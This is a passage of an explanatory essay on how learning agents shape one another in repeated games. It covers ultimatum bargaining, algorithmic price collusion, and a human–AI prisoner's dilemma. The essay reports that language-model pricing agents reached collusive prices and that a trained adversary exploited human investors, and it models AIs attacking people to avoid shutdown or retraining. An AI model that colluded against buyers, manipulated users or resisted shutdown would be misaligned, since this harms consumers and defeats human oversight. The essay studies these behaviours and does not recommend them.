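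The result depended on which side was noisier. With 1% noise among proposers, the usual offer settled at 9 if responders had 10% noise, 7 if they had 1%, 3 if they had 0.1%, and 1, the smallest possible offer, if they had 0.01%. Noisy proposers keep making low offers, which give responders a reason to stop refusing, while noise among responders keeps reintroducing refusals. In a simpler game with only two offers, Gale and colleagues prove that refusals can survive small amounts of noise if responders are more than about 5.8 times as noisy as proposers.

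They expect responders to be the noisier side, because a responder who gets low offers has little at stake and less reason to pay attention. They also warn against putting much weight on the exact offers, since different assumptions about noise give different numbers. A shaper who persists with low offers has the same effect on responders as a noisy proposer, except that she does it deliberately.

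### What people accept

Roth and Erev used data from experiments in Israel, Japan, Slovenia and the United States, in which people played ten rounds, each with a different partner. Their counts for the first two rounds, summed across the four countries and rescaled to a pie of 10, show how risky a low offer is at the start. Each row covers demands that round to the same whole number.

| Proposer's demand | Times made | Times refused | Proposer's average payoff |
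|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 105 | 16 (15%) | 4.24 |
| 6 | 57 | 11 (19%) | 4.84 |
| 7 | 25 | 13 (52%) | 3.36 |
| 8 | 13 | 8 (62%) | 3.08 |
| 9 | 13 | 8 (62%) | 3.46 |

Refusals destroyed about a quarter of the pies. Proposers did best on average by demanding 6, so a proposer who learned from these results would demand slightly more than half. The counts for the highest demands are small, but the drop between 6 and 7 is large.

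The most common demand in the first round was 5 in every country. By the tenth it was still 5 in Slovenia and the United States, 6 in Israel, and 5.5 or 6 in Japan. Roth and Erev's simulations, started from each country's first two rounds, produced similar differences. The most common demand typically moved from 5 to 6 by the fourth round in the Israeli simulations, but stayed at 5 for more than 1,000 rounds in the Slovenian ones. Demands near 9 took far longer to become the most common, with 9 taking up to a million rounds even in a version where players slowly forget the past, which favours high demands.

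Since partners changed every round, a proposer had no reason to teach her responder.

Researchers can see responders learn only if responders keep receiving low offers, which proposers soon stop making. Cooper, Feltovich and colleagues (2003), in *Relative versus Absolute Speed of Adjustment in Strategic Environments*, addressed this problem by varying how much experience proposers and responders accumulated. Their design allowed researchers to observe for the first time the learning that the models predict for responders.

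Later evidence fits the models less well. Cooper and Dutcher (2011), in *The dynamics of responder behavior in ultimatum games*, pooled data from seven papers in which people played repeatedly with changing partners. With experience, responders became more likely to accept high offers and to refuse low ones. A naive learner who cares only about money would never learn to refuse low offers.

Cooper and Dutcher conclude that reciprocity, a willingness to reward good treatment and punish bad, fits the data best. If refusing an offer of 2 gives the responder satisfaction worth 3 points, his slope is 2 − 3 = −1 for each low offer, and he learns with practice to refuse. His satisfaction then offsets part of the money that a refusal destroys.

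Receiving low offers still seems to make individuals more willing to accept later ones. Cooper and Dutcher found that a person was more likely to accept a given offer if the previous offer had been smaller. Similarly, Xiang, Lohrenz and Montague found in 2013 that people used to low offers were more likely to accept the same offers than people used to high ones. A shaper could use this by making a few very low offers before the one she wants the learner to accept, but he would probably refuse most of them, and each refusal would cost her a whole pie.

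### Committing to refuse

A responder can also shape the proposer. Suppose he refuses every offer of 2, and the proposer is a naive learner with a step size of 0.1 who at first always offers 2. The slope of her expected payoff towards even offers is 5, so she makes an even offer half the time in the second round and always from the third. Compared with accepting, he loses 2 points in the first round, gains 0.5 on average in the second and gains 3 in each later round. He is ahead by the third round, and his refusals destroy 15 points on average. She learns faster than he did in the earlier example, partly because she loses 5 points from each refusal compared with an even offer, while he loses only 2.

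Refusing a low offer benefits the responder only if the same proposer comes back or hears about it. *Simultaneous but independent ultimatum game* cites a 1999 experiment by Slembeck in which responders refused more often when they had fixed partners, presumably because they wanted a reputation for toughness that would bring them better offers. Gale and colleagues suggest that people bring this habit into one-off games from everyday bargaining, where refusing a poor deal often protects their reputation or leaves time to look for a better deal.

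The LOLA rule described earlier can lead a responder to the same defence. With the term for the proposer's next learning step, the slope of his payoff becomes

$$2(1 - f) - 8\delta\,(5 - 2a),$$

where δ is the step size he assumes for the proposer. If both probabilities are one half and δ is 0.1, the slope is 1 − 3.2 = −2.2, and he moves towards refusing. If δ is below about 0.03, the first term wins and he moves towards accepting.

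When two LOLA agents play each other, both starting at one half and using 0.1 for their own step size and for δ, the proposer always makes even offers after three updates, and the responder would refuse any offer of 2. Refusals destroy about 9 points along the way. In chicken, most LOLA pairs with this step size end up crashing forever, but here the proposer can always make an even offer, which earns her 5 whatever the responder would do with a low one. The split depends on the step sizes. If both are 0.01 instead, the responder learns to accept 2 and the proposer gets 8.

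A proposer who uses LOLA against a naive responder gains less from foresight than the shaper in the first example. Her slope is 5 − 8a − 16δ(1 − f). With both probabilities at one half and δ equal to the responder's true step size of 0.025, the slope is 0.8, so she still moves towards even offers, and looking one step ahead is not enough, as in the stag hunt.

A naive responder gradually learns to accept low offers if proposers keep making them. Suppose he starts by refusing every offer of 2, his step size is 0.025, and proposers try a low offer in 1% of rounds. His chance of accepting then rises by 0.0005 a round and passes 5/8 after 1,250 rounds, when low offers become profitable for proposers. In one set of simulations by Gale and colleagues, where noise fell as the stakes rose, responders who began by insisting on a minimum between 1 and 9 out of 40 usually kept exactly that minimum.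 Those who began by insisting on more than 10 mostly ended up with 10, a quarter of the pie.

### Two demands at once

In the Nash demand game, both players state at the same time how much of the pie they want. If the demands add up to no more than the pie, each player gets what they asked for. Otherwise both get nothing. With a pie of 10, any two demands that add up to exactly 10 form a Nash equilibrium, so any division of the pie can occur in equilibrium.

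Suppose the learner best-responds to the frequencies of the shaper's past demands and starts as if he had already seen her demand 5 three times. She demands the same amount above 5 in every round until he accepts what is left.

| Shaper's demand | Rounds in which both get nothing | Pie destroyed | Her gain per round afterwards | First round in which she is ahead of an even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
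| 6 | 1 | 10 | +1 | 7 |
| 7 | 3 | 30 | +2 | 11 |
| 8 | 5 | 50 | +3 | 14 |
| 9 | 13 | 130 | +4 | 30 |

Once the learner gives in, he loses in each round exactly what the shaper gains. An impatient shaper should ask for only a little more than half, because the learner gives in sooner when he has less to give up.

People do settle on different divisions depending on how they start. Gale and colleagues describe a 1992 experiment by Binmore and others in which a randomly assigned conditioning phase steered groups of subjects towards different long-run demands in a Nash demand game. When the researchers later asked what a fair demand would be, each group's median answer was close to the median demand it had settled on. A conditioned player may therefore come to see the division as fair, which would make the shaper's gain more secure.

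If two shapers both demand 8, their demands add up to 16 and neither gets anything until one gives way. A player who gives way by demanding 2 is sure of 2 a round. In a single round, holding out is better if the other is more than 25% likely to give way, whereas the chicken game that Lu and colleagues used requires more than 99%. A long game requires a much smaller chance. With 100 rounds left, waiting one more round gives up 2 points, while winning the standoff gains 6 extra points in every remaining round, so waiting is worthwhile if the chance that the other gives way in the next round is above about one in 300.

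If both players can demand only 8 or 2, there is an equilibrium in which each demands 8 three quarters of the time. Their demands clash in 56% of rounds, and each averages 2, so together they get only 4 of the 10 points. How much two greedy players lose depends in large part on the rules for incompatible demands. In the negotiation over hats and books described earlier, two greedy players still got 55 each.

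## Who pays when two agents shape each other to their mutual benefit?

When two shapers reward each other's cooperation, as pairs of M-FOS agents did in the prisoner's dilemma, both gain. If the two players are firms, their customers may lose more than the firms gain.

In the earlier market, the price minus the unit cost is 1 minus total output. Two competing firms produce 1/3 each. They would earn the most together by producing 1/4 each, which adds up to a monopolist's output. The table shows what happens if each firm picks one of these two outputs, with all amounts multiplied by 144 to avoid fractions.

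| Outputs | First firm | Second firm | Buyers' surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 and 1/3 | 16 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| 1/4 and 1/3 | 15 | 20 | 24.5 | 59.5 |
| 1/4 and 1/4 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 54 |

Subtracting 15 from each firm's profit leaves 5, 3, 1 and 0, the payoffs of the first section's prisoner's dilemma. Producing 1/4 corresponds to cooperating and producing 1/3 to defecting, so the earlier results about shaping in that game apply to these firms too. If both firms play tit-for-tat, each gains 2 points compared with mutual defection. Buyers lose 14 points. The firms get 4 of these, and the other 10 go to nobody, because some people who would have paid more than the product costs to make no longer buy it. In the original units, the firms together gain 1/36, buyers lose 7/72, and the 5/72 difference goes to nobody. Each firm earns 1/8, as much as a firm that commits first, and neither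 has to be the follower.

An extorter would harm buyers less than a partner who plays tit-for-tat, though the learner does better with tit-for-tat. With an extortion factor of 3 and a learner who always cooperates, the shaper holds back output in only 64% of rounds. The two firms then gain 3.6 points together and buyers lose 11.6, a net loss of 8.

### Pricing programs that learn to charge more

Firms can reach high prices without any agreement. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let two programs set prices in a simulated market. The firms' products differ slightly, so a firm that charges more than its rival loses only some of its customers.

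Each program used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of estimates. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the long-run profit from charging price a when the two firms' last prices were s. With 15 possible prices there are 225 pairs of last prices, and the table has 3,375 entries. After each round the program changes only the entry it has just used:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right],$$

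where π is the profit it earned, s′ is the new pair of prices, α is the learning rate and δ = 0.95 is the value of a point one round later. The program chooses prices at random at first and experiments less and less as time goes on. Neither program is a shaper, because the rule treats the rival's price as part of the surroundings. But each program's next price can depend on the rival's last one, as in tit-for-tat.

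The researchers measured profits on a scale from 0% at the competitive equilibrium to 100% at the monopoly price. In the main setting the programs averaged 85% over 1,000 runs. The average was 64% with three firms and 56% with four. Profits fell to 16% when a point in the next round was worth only 0.35 of a point now, and they were also small for programs without memory. Both results would be expected if the prospect of retaliation keeps prices high.

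To test this, the researchers waited until both programs had settled, then forced one to undercut its rival for a single round. The rival cut its own price in the next round, and both prices usually climbed back within five to seven rounds. The firm forced to cut its price ended up worse off in more than 95% of cases, losing 3–4% of its discounted profits on average.

Buyers lose more than the firms gain in this market too. When the price rises from the competitive level of 1.47 to the monopoly level of 1.93, the two firms together earn 0.23 more per round and buyers lose 0.39, by the standard formula for buyers' surplus with this kind of demand.

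### Collusion or a failure to learn

Whether these programs collude depends on why they do not undercut each other. In 2018 the economist Joseph Harrington defined collusion as the use of strategies that reward a firm for keeping prices high and punish it for cutting them. Calvano and colleagues later called collusion genuine if such strategies sustain it, and spurious if the programs have not learned that undercutting would be profitable. They classed their own result as genuine because the programs retaliated against price cuts and because profits fell when the programs put less weight on future profits.

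Lopes de Moraes and De Losso dispute this in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026). They trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market and saw the same retaliation after a forced price cut. They then stopped the learning and ran further tests.

- They forced one program to raise its price instead of cutting it. In 960 pairs the rival still responded with a price cut, so the response does not single out undercutting.
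- In 89% of pairs, prices returned to the same long-run pattern from every one of the 225 starting points. Calvano and colleagues had found the same in 92% of their runs and read it as a way of restarting cooperation.
- They matched each program with a scripted rival that would keep its price high until someone undercut it, and then charge the competitive price forever. Within four rounds, 77% of the programs had undercut it.
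- They paired programs from different training runs. Within the original pairs, prices were on average 67% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. In the new pairs they were only 13% of the way.
- They computed the most profitable plan against each program's frozen partner. It would have earned 17.5% more on average than the program was earning.

The last result conflicts with the 2020 paper, which found both programs playing best responses in about half of the runs and concluded that nobody could exploit them much after training. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier check missed the profitable plans because it covered only single-step improvements, while those plans keep deviating. Part of the gap comes from how long the programs trained. They stopped training their main programs after two million rounds, and when they trained five pairs until play was stable,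 as Calvano and colleagues had, the possible gain fell to 10.4%, though five pairs are too few to tell how large the gap is.

*Learning to Charge More* (2025) supports the sceptics for one kind of Q-learning. It gives conditions under which the programs lock in at high prices once experimentation ends, puts a lower bound on the probability that they do, and classes this outcome as spurious. The relevance of Q-learning is also in doubt, since *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) finds no evidence that it is widely used for pricing.

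Buyers pay the same price whether the collusion is genuine or spurious, but the remedies differ. If high prices depend on two programs having trained together, a new competitor or a change of software would lower prices for a while. Calvano and colleagues tried a milder version of this by matching programs from different runs and letting them go on learning. Profits dropped from 85% to about 20% on their scale, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of rounds.

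### High prices without threats

Banning retaliation would not be enough to protect buyers. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) studies two sellers with no costs and a fixed number of customers, who all buy from the cheaper seller. Prices can range from just above 0 to 1, and competition pushes them almost to 0.

Suppose one seller ignores her rival and draws her price uniformly at random between 0 and 1 every round. A rival who charges p is cheaper with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average, which is highest at p = 1/2. If he is a no-regret learner, he settles near 1/2 and earns 1/4. She makes the sale whenever she draws a price below 1/2 and earns 1/8 on average, so buyers pay an average of 3/8 in total.

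She can do better by choosing the odds more carefully. If her price is above p with probability 0.37/p, for every p between 0.37 and 1, he earns about 0.37 whatever he charges in that range. A tiny adjustment to these odds then leads him to charge just below 1. She undercuts him in 63% of rounds and also earns about 0.37, so buyers pay about 0.74. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found payoffs close to these when they computed the best fixed strategy on grids of up to 200 prices.

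This is the leader's strategy played against a learner, and here the learner gains as much as the shaper. Everybody still buys, so total surplus is unchanged and buyers lose exactly what the sellers gain. If the learner also has no swap regret, neither seller could do noticeably better with any other algorithm. Both sellers are then optimising without threats, which does not fit the view that high prices must come from threats or a failure to optimise.

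The result depends on the two sellers behaving differently. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that prices become competitive if both use mean-based no-regret algorithms, and earlier work showed the same for sellers with no swap regret. A regulator who required only the first seller to use such an algorithm would leave the second with a strong reason to push prices up.

### Language models that set prices

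Q-learning needs hundreds of thousands of rounds, which limits its practical use. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put language models in the market Calvano and colleagues had used and told them to maximise long-run profit. The instructions did not mention cooperation or retaliation, and the models could communicate only through their prices. They quickly reached prices well above the competitive level.

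Small changes to the instructions affected prices and profits. A prompt that repeated the aim of long-run profit led to profits near the monopoly level. A prompt that mentioned selling more by lowering the price led to lower prices, though still above competitive ones. The first prompt also led the models to write more about avoiding price wars. To test whether such reasoning affects prices, Fish and colleagues rewound a session, replaced the model's written reasoning with a warning of a price war, and let the session continue. Prices were substantially higher as a result. The main results also held for GPT-5.2, a newer model, with a high level of reasoning.

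In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models that sold several products divided the market between them. If each seller keeps the product it can make more cheaply, some production costs fall, but buyers of each product face a single seller.

Firms may also use models from different companies. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) ran markets of four firms with the cheapest versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek, with reasoning set to the minimum. On the same profit scale, markets where all four firms used one model reached 79% with Claude, 72% with Gemini and 24% with DeepSeek. Markets with only GPT gained nothing because prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away, which hurts both firms and buyers.

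When Lee mixed the models, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini opened with the highest price and usually kept its price up, while its partners charged a few cents less and won more customers. Once a market had settled, Gemini responded to a new undercut only about one time in five. The other colluding firms therefore gained more from its high prices than it did, just as the follower gains more than the leader when one of two firms leads on price. Lee's results may not hold for more capable models, since the four tested were small and did little reasoning.

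### Evidence from real markets

Lee cites a 2024 study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad and three co-authors. In local markets with only two firms, margins rose when both used pricing software but not when only one did. This pattern fits programs that raise prices together better than it fits software that helps each firm judge what customers will pay, since in that case a single adopter should have gained too. Lee also cites evidence from Musolff (2022) that sellers on Amazon adjust prices in patterns consistent with unspoken collusion.

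Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Adams and others, which found that the share of pricing jobs involving AI has grown more than tenfold since 2010. It also found that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. Better estimates of demand could also explain that faster growth, and none of these studies shows what the programs had learned to do.

### Bidders who pay each other

In an auction, the bidders' mutual benefit can come at the seller's expense. Suppose two programs bid for an item in every round, and the highest bidder wins and pays the other's bid. The item is worth 10 to one bidder and 6 to the other. If each bids what the item is worth to it, the first wins, pays 6 and gains 4.

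Now the first bidder offers the second 0.5 for every round in which the second bids 0. The second bidder earns nothing from any other bid up to 10 and loses money on higher bids, so a no-regret learner soon bids 0 nearly every time. The first bidder then gains 10 − 0.5 = 9.5 a round.

| | First bidder | Second bidder | Seller | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payments | 4 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| First bidder pays 0.5 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 10 |

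The item still goes to the bidder who values it most, so the payments only transfer the seller's 6 points to the bidders. In the stag hunt, similar payments raised the total because there was no third party to lose points.

Yoav Kolumbus, Joseph Halpern and Éva Tardos found in 2024 that players in a broad class of games gain by letting their learning agents pay each other, often with benefits for everyone in the game. In auctions, however, the players' equilibrium choice of payments can leave the seller with little revenue. Bidders do not always need payments to reduce the seller's revenue. Fish and colleagues found that language models colluded in auctions where the winner pays their own bid.

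### Alliances in zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, two shapers cannot both gain. With three players, two can gain together, but the third must lose as much as they gain combined. For example, suppose Ann, Ben and Cem share 6 points, and Ann and Ben each decide whether to attack Cem.

| | Ann | Ben | Cem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody attacks | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ann and Ben both attack | 3 | 3 | 0 |
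| Only Ann attacks | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Only Ben attacks | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Ann and Ben each earn 1 point more by staying out, whatever the other does. Their alliance is therefore a prisoner's dilemma inside a game whose total payoff never changes. If they learn to reward each other's attacks, each gains 1 point and Cem loses 2.

Edward Hughes and colleagues argued in 2020 that forming an alliance in a many-player zero-sum game can be a social dilemma. Their ordinary reinforcement learners failed to form alliances, but learners that could sign contracts with each other did. In such games, a method that helps some agents cooperate also helps them gain at the other players' expense.

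### Shaping more than one learner

*Leading the Pack* (Souly, Willi and colleagues, 2023) extended SHAPER to games with three to five players and compared it with LOLA and with groups of naive learners. A single SHAPER agent usually raised the total payoff more than LOLA did. With three players, it exploited the others in all four games, but its success varied in larger groups. The advantage of both methods over naive learning shrank as the number of players grew.

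Exploitation affects learners differently in larger groups. In the version of the prisoner's dilemma that Souly and colleagues used, defecting earns a player 1 point more than cooperating, and each cooperator adds 2 points to every other player's payoff. Suppose that in a game with five players, all the shapers defect and all the learners cooperate. The table gives the changes in payoff from a game in which everyone defects.

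| Number of shapers | Each shaper | Each learner | All five players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +8 | +5 | +28 |
| 2 | +6 | +3 | +21 |
| 3 | +4 | +1 | +14 |
| 4 | +2 | −1 | +7 |

Learners gain as long as there are at least two of them, because they benefit from each other's cooperation. A lone learner loses, just as in the two-player game. Each additional shaper leaves one fewer cooperator, which lowers the total payoff by 7. This fits the experiments, where the total was highest when shapers made up about a third of the group and fell when they became the majority.

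In the snowdrift game, the players share a blocked road, and only one of them has to shovel. Adding shapers raised the total payoff because the remaining naive learner did the shoveling. Adding shapers did not help in the stag hunt or a similar game about a shared resource, which both need several cooperators.

The reason may be that this stag hunt differs from the two-player version. It has five players, hunting lowers a player's payoff by 3, and the hunt succeeds only if at least three take part. Each hunter then adds 1.2 to the payoff of every player, including those who stay home. If exactly three hunt, they get 0.6 each and the other two get 3.6. No player gains by switching alone, but each shaper does best as one of the two who stay home, much as each driver in chicken does best when the other swerves. Two SHAPERs coordinated in a three-player game, with one cooperating and the other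 defecting, but failed to in larger groups.

A shaper can always earn close to the Stackelberg value against one no-regret learner without weakly dominated actions, but D'Andrea (2022) shows in *Playing Against No-Regret Players* that this guarantee fails with two learners. In his example, the learners each get 1 if they coordinate on either of two outcomes and 0 otherwise. The shaper gets 1 from one of those outcomes and 0 from the other. Her Stackelberg value is 1 because it assumes the learners choose the equilibrium she likes best. But the learners have no regret even if they always play the outcome that gives her 0.

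That example relies on a favourable choice of equilibrium, so D'Andrea gives another in which the shaper gets less than she would in even her worst equilibrium. The learners again get 1 each when they coordinate, and the shaper then gets 0. When they miscoordinate, she gets 1 in one case and −1 in the other. She averages 0 in every equilibrium between the learners. But their learning rules can lead them through a three-round cycle in which they coordinate twice and then miscoordinate in the way that gives her −1. She then averages −1/3 and the learners average 2/3 each, so all three do worse than if the learners always coordinated.

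In both examples the shaper has only one action, so she cannot influence the learners. The examples show that the guarantee fails, not that shaping two learners is usually harder. D'Andrea proves that a weaker guarantee holds if the learners have no swap regret. The shaper can then secure nearly what she would get if she committed to her best strategy and the learners played the correlated equilibrium that is worst for her. In the second example that amount is −1/3.

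## Which of these games do capable AI systems and people play with each other?

In the games so far, a researcher or a market set the payoffs. Interactions between people and capable AI systems have no given payoffs, so researchers have to propose them. Their proposals range from a game of pure common interest to a prisoner's dilemma.

### Assistance games

In an assistance game, a machine tries to do what a person wants without knowing what that is. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, defines it as a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward. Only the human knows the reward function, but both know the probability of each possible one. The shared reward gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, so neither aim has to be built in.

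In this game, the person is the shaper and the machine is the learner. Suppose she spends three minutes showing it how she likes her files sorted, and its help then saves her a minute a day. Both players lose a point for each minute she spends and gain one for each minute she saves, so both are 3 points down at first, break even after three days and are ahead from the fourth. As in the first lunch game, neither can gain at the other's expense.

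A person and an AI assistant who share a goal can still fail to coordinate. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives them learning rules that together guarantee about 63% of the reward of the best joint plan, minus a shortfall that grows with the number of rounds T like T^(3/4). If they agree beforehand which of the person's action sequences stand for which of the assistant's plans, the shortfall grows only like √T. Over 10,000 rounds, these shortfalls would be 1,000 and 100, ignoring other factors. Handling many possible goals is also difficult. Earlier work mostly covered toy problems with around ten possible goals or fewer, while *AssistanceZero* (2025) attempts an environment with about 10^400.

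The model assumes that the machine already shares the person's goal, but instilling that goal is the hard part of training. It also leaves out the firm that sells the assistant. The assistant and its user may have identical aims in a coding task while the firm and the user disagree about the subscription price.

Conflict also returns when the machine serves several people. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that watches people choose and then maximises the sum of their payoffs. Suppose option A is worth 5 to Ann and nothing to Ben, while B is worth 4 to Ann and 3 to Ben. The robot should pick B, but if Ann's choices lead it to infer that B is worthless to her, it picks A. Ann gains 1 and Ben loses 3, a wasteful transfer that lowers the total by 2. The paper examines how far having to choose worse options during the demonstration discourages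 people from misleading the robot.

### A prisoner's dilemma between humans and AIs

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, start from the opposite assumption, that an AI's goals conflict with people's. They treat humanity as one player and AIs as the other. Each can attack the other or leave it alone, and a human attack includes shutting an AI down or retraining it. If neither attacks, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Dividing these payoffs by 1,000 gives the 5, 3, 1 and 0 of the prisoner's dilemma in the first section.

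The payoffs rest on four assumptions: an attacker can take resources the other side would have used, attacks destroy part of what the sides are fighting over, attacking is better than having to defend, and two attacks destroy more than one. Small changes to the payoffs would give a different game. It would be chicken if mutual attack left each side worse off than the victim of a one-sided attack, and a stag hunt if a one-sided attack earned less than peace. Salib and Goldstein mention both alternatives and choose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to resolve. Their argument also covers only AIs of moderate power, since people could reliably control a weaker AI and a much stronger one might need nothing from people.

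Tit-for-tat doesn't help here because a successful attack ends the game, so neither side gets another round in which to reward or punish the other. Salib and Goldstein instead consider how law could change the payoffs, and they compare three legal regimes.

| Legal regime | What happens in equilibrium | AI | Humans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIs have no rights | Both attack | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
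| Basic protections, such as a ban on needless deletion | Humans exploit the AI, and it obeys | 1,500 | 3,500 | 5,000 |
| Rights to make contracts, own property and sue | Both trade | Over 5,000 | Over 5,000 | Over 10,000 |

Salib and Goldstein call basic protections roughly zero-sum. If humans would otherwise exploit an AI that does not fight back, the protections raise the AI's payoff from 0 to 1,500 and lower the humans' payoff from 5,000 to 3,500. But both sides gain compared with mutual attack, so whether the protections are zero-sum depends on the baseline.

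The arrangement is also fragile. The AI must get more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and humans must keep more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone, so no level of protection keeps the peace unless a one-sided attack is worth more than 4,000. Humans would also have to keep a promise that requires them to give something up to an AI that may be growing stronger, and a side that expects to become the weaker one has a reason to attack early.

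Contracts increase the combined payoff. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing power. In the model, each side earns 3 from each exchange, and the game continues until someone attacks. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned more than the 5,000 it would get from a one-sided attack.

This turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, since a side that expects an attack still does better to attack and get 1,000 than to trade and get 0. If trade is worth V in total to each side, trading is better only when the probability that the other side trades is above 1,000/(V − 4,000). That threshold is 99.9% at 1,667 exchanges, 50% at 2,000 and about 17% at 3,333. A shaper can't win over a wary partner by trading for a few rounds while the partner attacks, since she would not survive the first round.

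Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and write that including it would generally just require more exchanges. That is true only if the players are very patient. If a point at the next exchange is worth d points now, endless trade at 3 points per exchange is worth 3/(1 − d), which reaches 5,000 only if d is at least 0.9994. They call their numbers schematic, so the exact threshold matters little, but the gains from each exchange have to be large compared with what an attack could seize.

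Trade also requires people to have something to offer. Salib and Goldstein argue that they could, because of comparative advantage. A lawyer who bills \$1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour still does better to pay an accountant \$300, because doing them herself would cost her \$500 in lost work. An AI short of computer chips might likewise hire people, since they don't need chips to live. But people do need energy, so an AI short of energy would do better to seize the power supply, as Salib and Goldstein concede, and contract rights would then not protect people.

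### Sellers and advisers

Everyday dealings with AI look more like commerce. Any price between the least a seller would accept and the most a buyer would pay leaves both better off than no sale, and changing the price within that range only transfers value between them. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), in which buyer agents bargain with seller agents, calls its setting zero-sum. That is accurate for the price once a sale happens, but if the agents fail to agree on a deal that would benefit both sides, the surplus from that deal is lost.

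An adviser who earns commission has more room to do harm. Suppose product A is worth 10 to the client after he has paid for it and earns the adviser 1, while product B is worth 6 to him and earns her 3. He cannot tell them apart and buys whatever she recommends. If she recommends B instead of A, she gains 2 and he loses 4, another wasteful transfer. Both are still better off than if he had bought nothing, so a firm that used no purchase as its baseline could truthfully report that everybody gained. The same conflict arises when the operator of a recommendation program earns more from some items than others.

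### Steering people with a model of how they choose

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, tested whether a machine can shape people by choosing their rewards. Their method has four steps:

1. Record people doing a task under ordinary conditions.
2. Train a neural network, the learner model, to predict each person's next choice from their past choices and rewards.
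3. Freeze that model and train a second program, the adversary, to steer it. This is practical because the adversary needs far more practice than people could supply.
4. Let the adversary play new people, while the learner model follows each person's choices and keeps the adversary informed.

In one task, people repeatedly chose between two squares, either of which might hide a one-cent reward. An adversary tried to make them prefer one square, but it had to place exactly 25 rewards on each over the whole task. It rewarded the target square when a person was likely to pick it, and used up the other square's rewards when the person was unlikely to pick that one. The 157 participants chose the target square 70% of the time. This did not necessarily reduce their earnings, since choosing the same square every time would have earned 25 cents, whichever square it was.

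In another task, people had to press a key for common shapes and not press it for rare ones. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes and did not see how anyone responded. People made 11.7 mistakes on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

The trust task is closest to the games in the earlier sections. In each of ten rounds, a person (the investor) receives 20 units and chooses how many to send to the adversary (the trustee). The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee returns 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the tripled amount. Each unit the person sends adds 2 to the total, which benefits both players if they divide it suitably, while each unit the trustee returns only transfers value. The person gains from sending units only if the trustee returns more than a third of the tripled amount.

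Dezfouli and colleagues trained one trustee to maximise its own earnings and tested it on 209 people. They trained another to make the two players' total earnings equal and tested it on 155.

The selfish trustee began with generous repayments and then cut them sharply. If a person sent only about a fifth of the money in an early round, it returned up to 75% to encourage them to send more. In the last round it returned nothing. It earned significantly more than the fair trustee or one that repaid at random. In simulations by Dezfouli and colleagues, it earned roughly 260 to 300 units over the ten rounds. A trustee's earnings alone don't show whether the investor gained or lost. If the trustee earns 280, the investor may end with anything from 107 to 320, compared with 200 for never sending anything.

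The fair trustee produced a significantly smaller gap between the players' earnings, but the players did not gain equally from the exchange. When a person sent 10 units, the trustee returned about 30% of the tripled amount, which left each player with about 20 for the round. The person would have had 20 by keeping the money, so the trustee received nearly all of the 20 units created. If the person sends everything and the trustee returns half, each ends the round with 30, which is a gain of 10 for the person and 30 for the trustee.

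The game was short and the stakes were a few dollars at most. Still, the same method and the same kind of learner produced either exploitation or a more even outcome, depending on the objective the researchers gave the trustee.

### Do people learn like the algorithms?

Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against Q-learning, the method behind the pricing programs described earlier. It steered Q-learners to the target square 73.4% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The adversary for people steered the model of human learners there 76.4% of the time. When the researchers swapped the two, the adversary for people succeeded only 55.2% of the time against Q-learners, and the one for Q-learners 58.1% of the time against the model of people. Knowing how to exploit a standard algorithm therefore helps little in exploiting people, but a shaper with records of how people behave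 can learn to exploit them.

People also care about more than the points. Many refuse low offers or resist extortion even when this leaves them worse off, as the earlier experiments found, and a naive learner would do neither. People may also treat machines differently from other people. *The effects of social presence on cooperative trust with algorithms* builds on an earlier observation that people are less inclined to honour trust when an algorithm extends it. A machine that tries to teach cooperation by cooperating first might therefore get less in return than a person would.

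*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* suggests one way people do resemble a simple learning rule. If people average a machine's record without weighing how much each case mattered, an adviser could gain their trust with nine honest recommendations on cheap items and then exploit it with a dishonest recommendation on an expensive item, though nobody tried this in the experiments.

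### Agents of unequal ability

People increasingly let AI agents bargain for them, and the agents differ in skill. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents bought and sold employees' belongings. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that 69 employees took part for a week in December 2025, each with a budget of \$100. The company ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then its most advanced model. In the other two, it randomly gave some people the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

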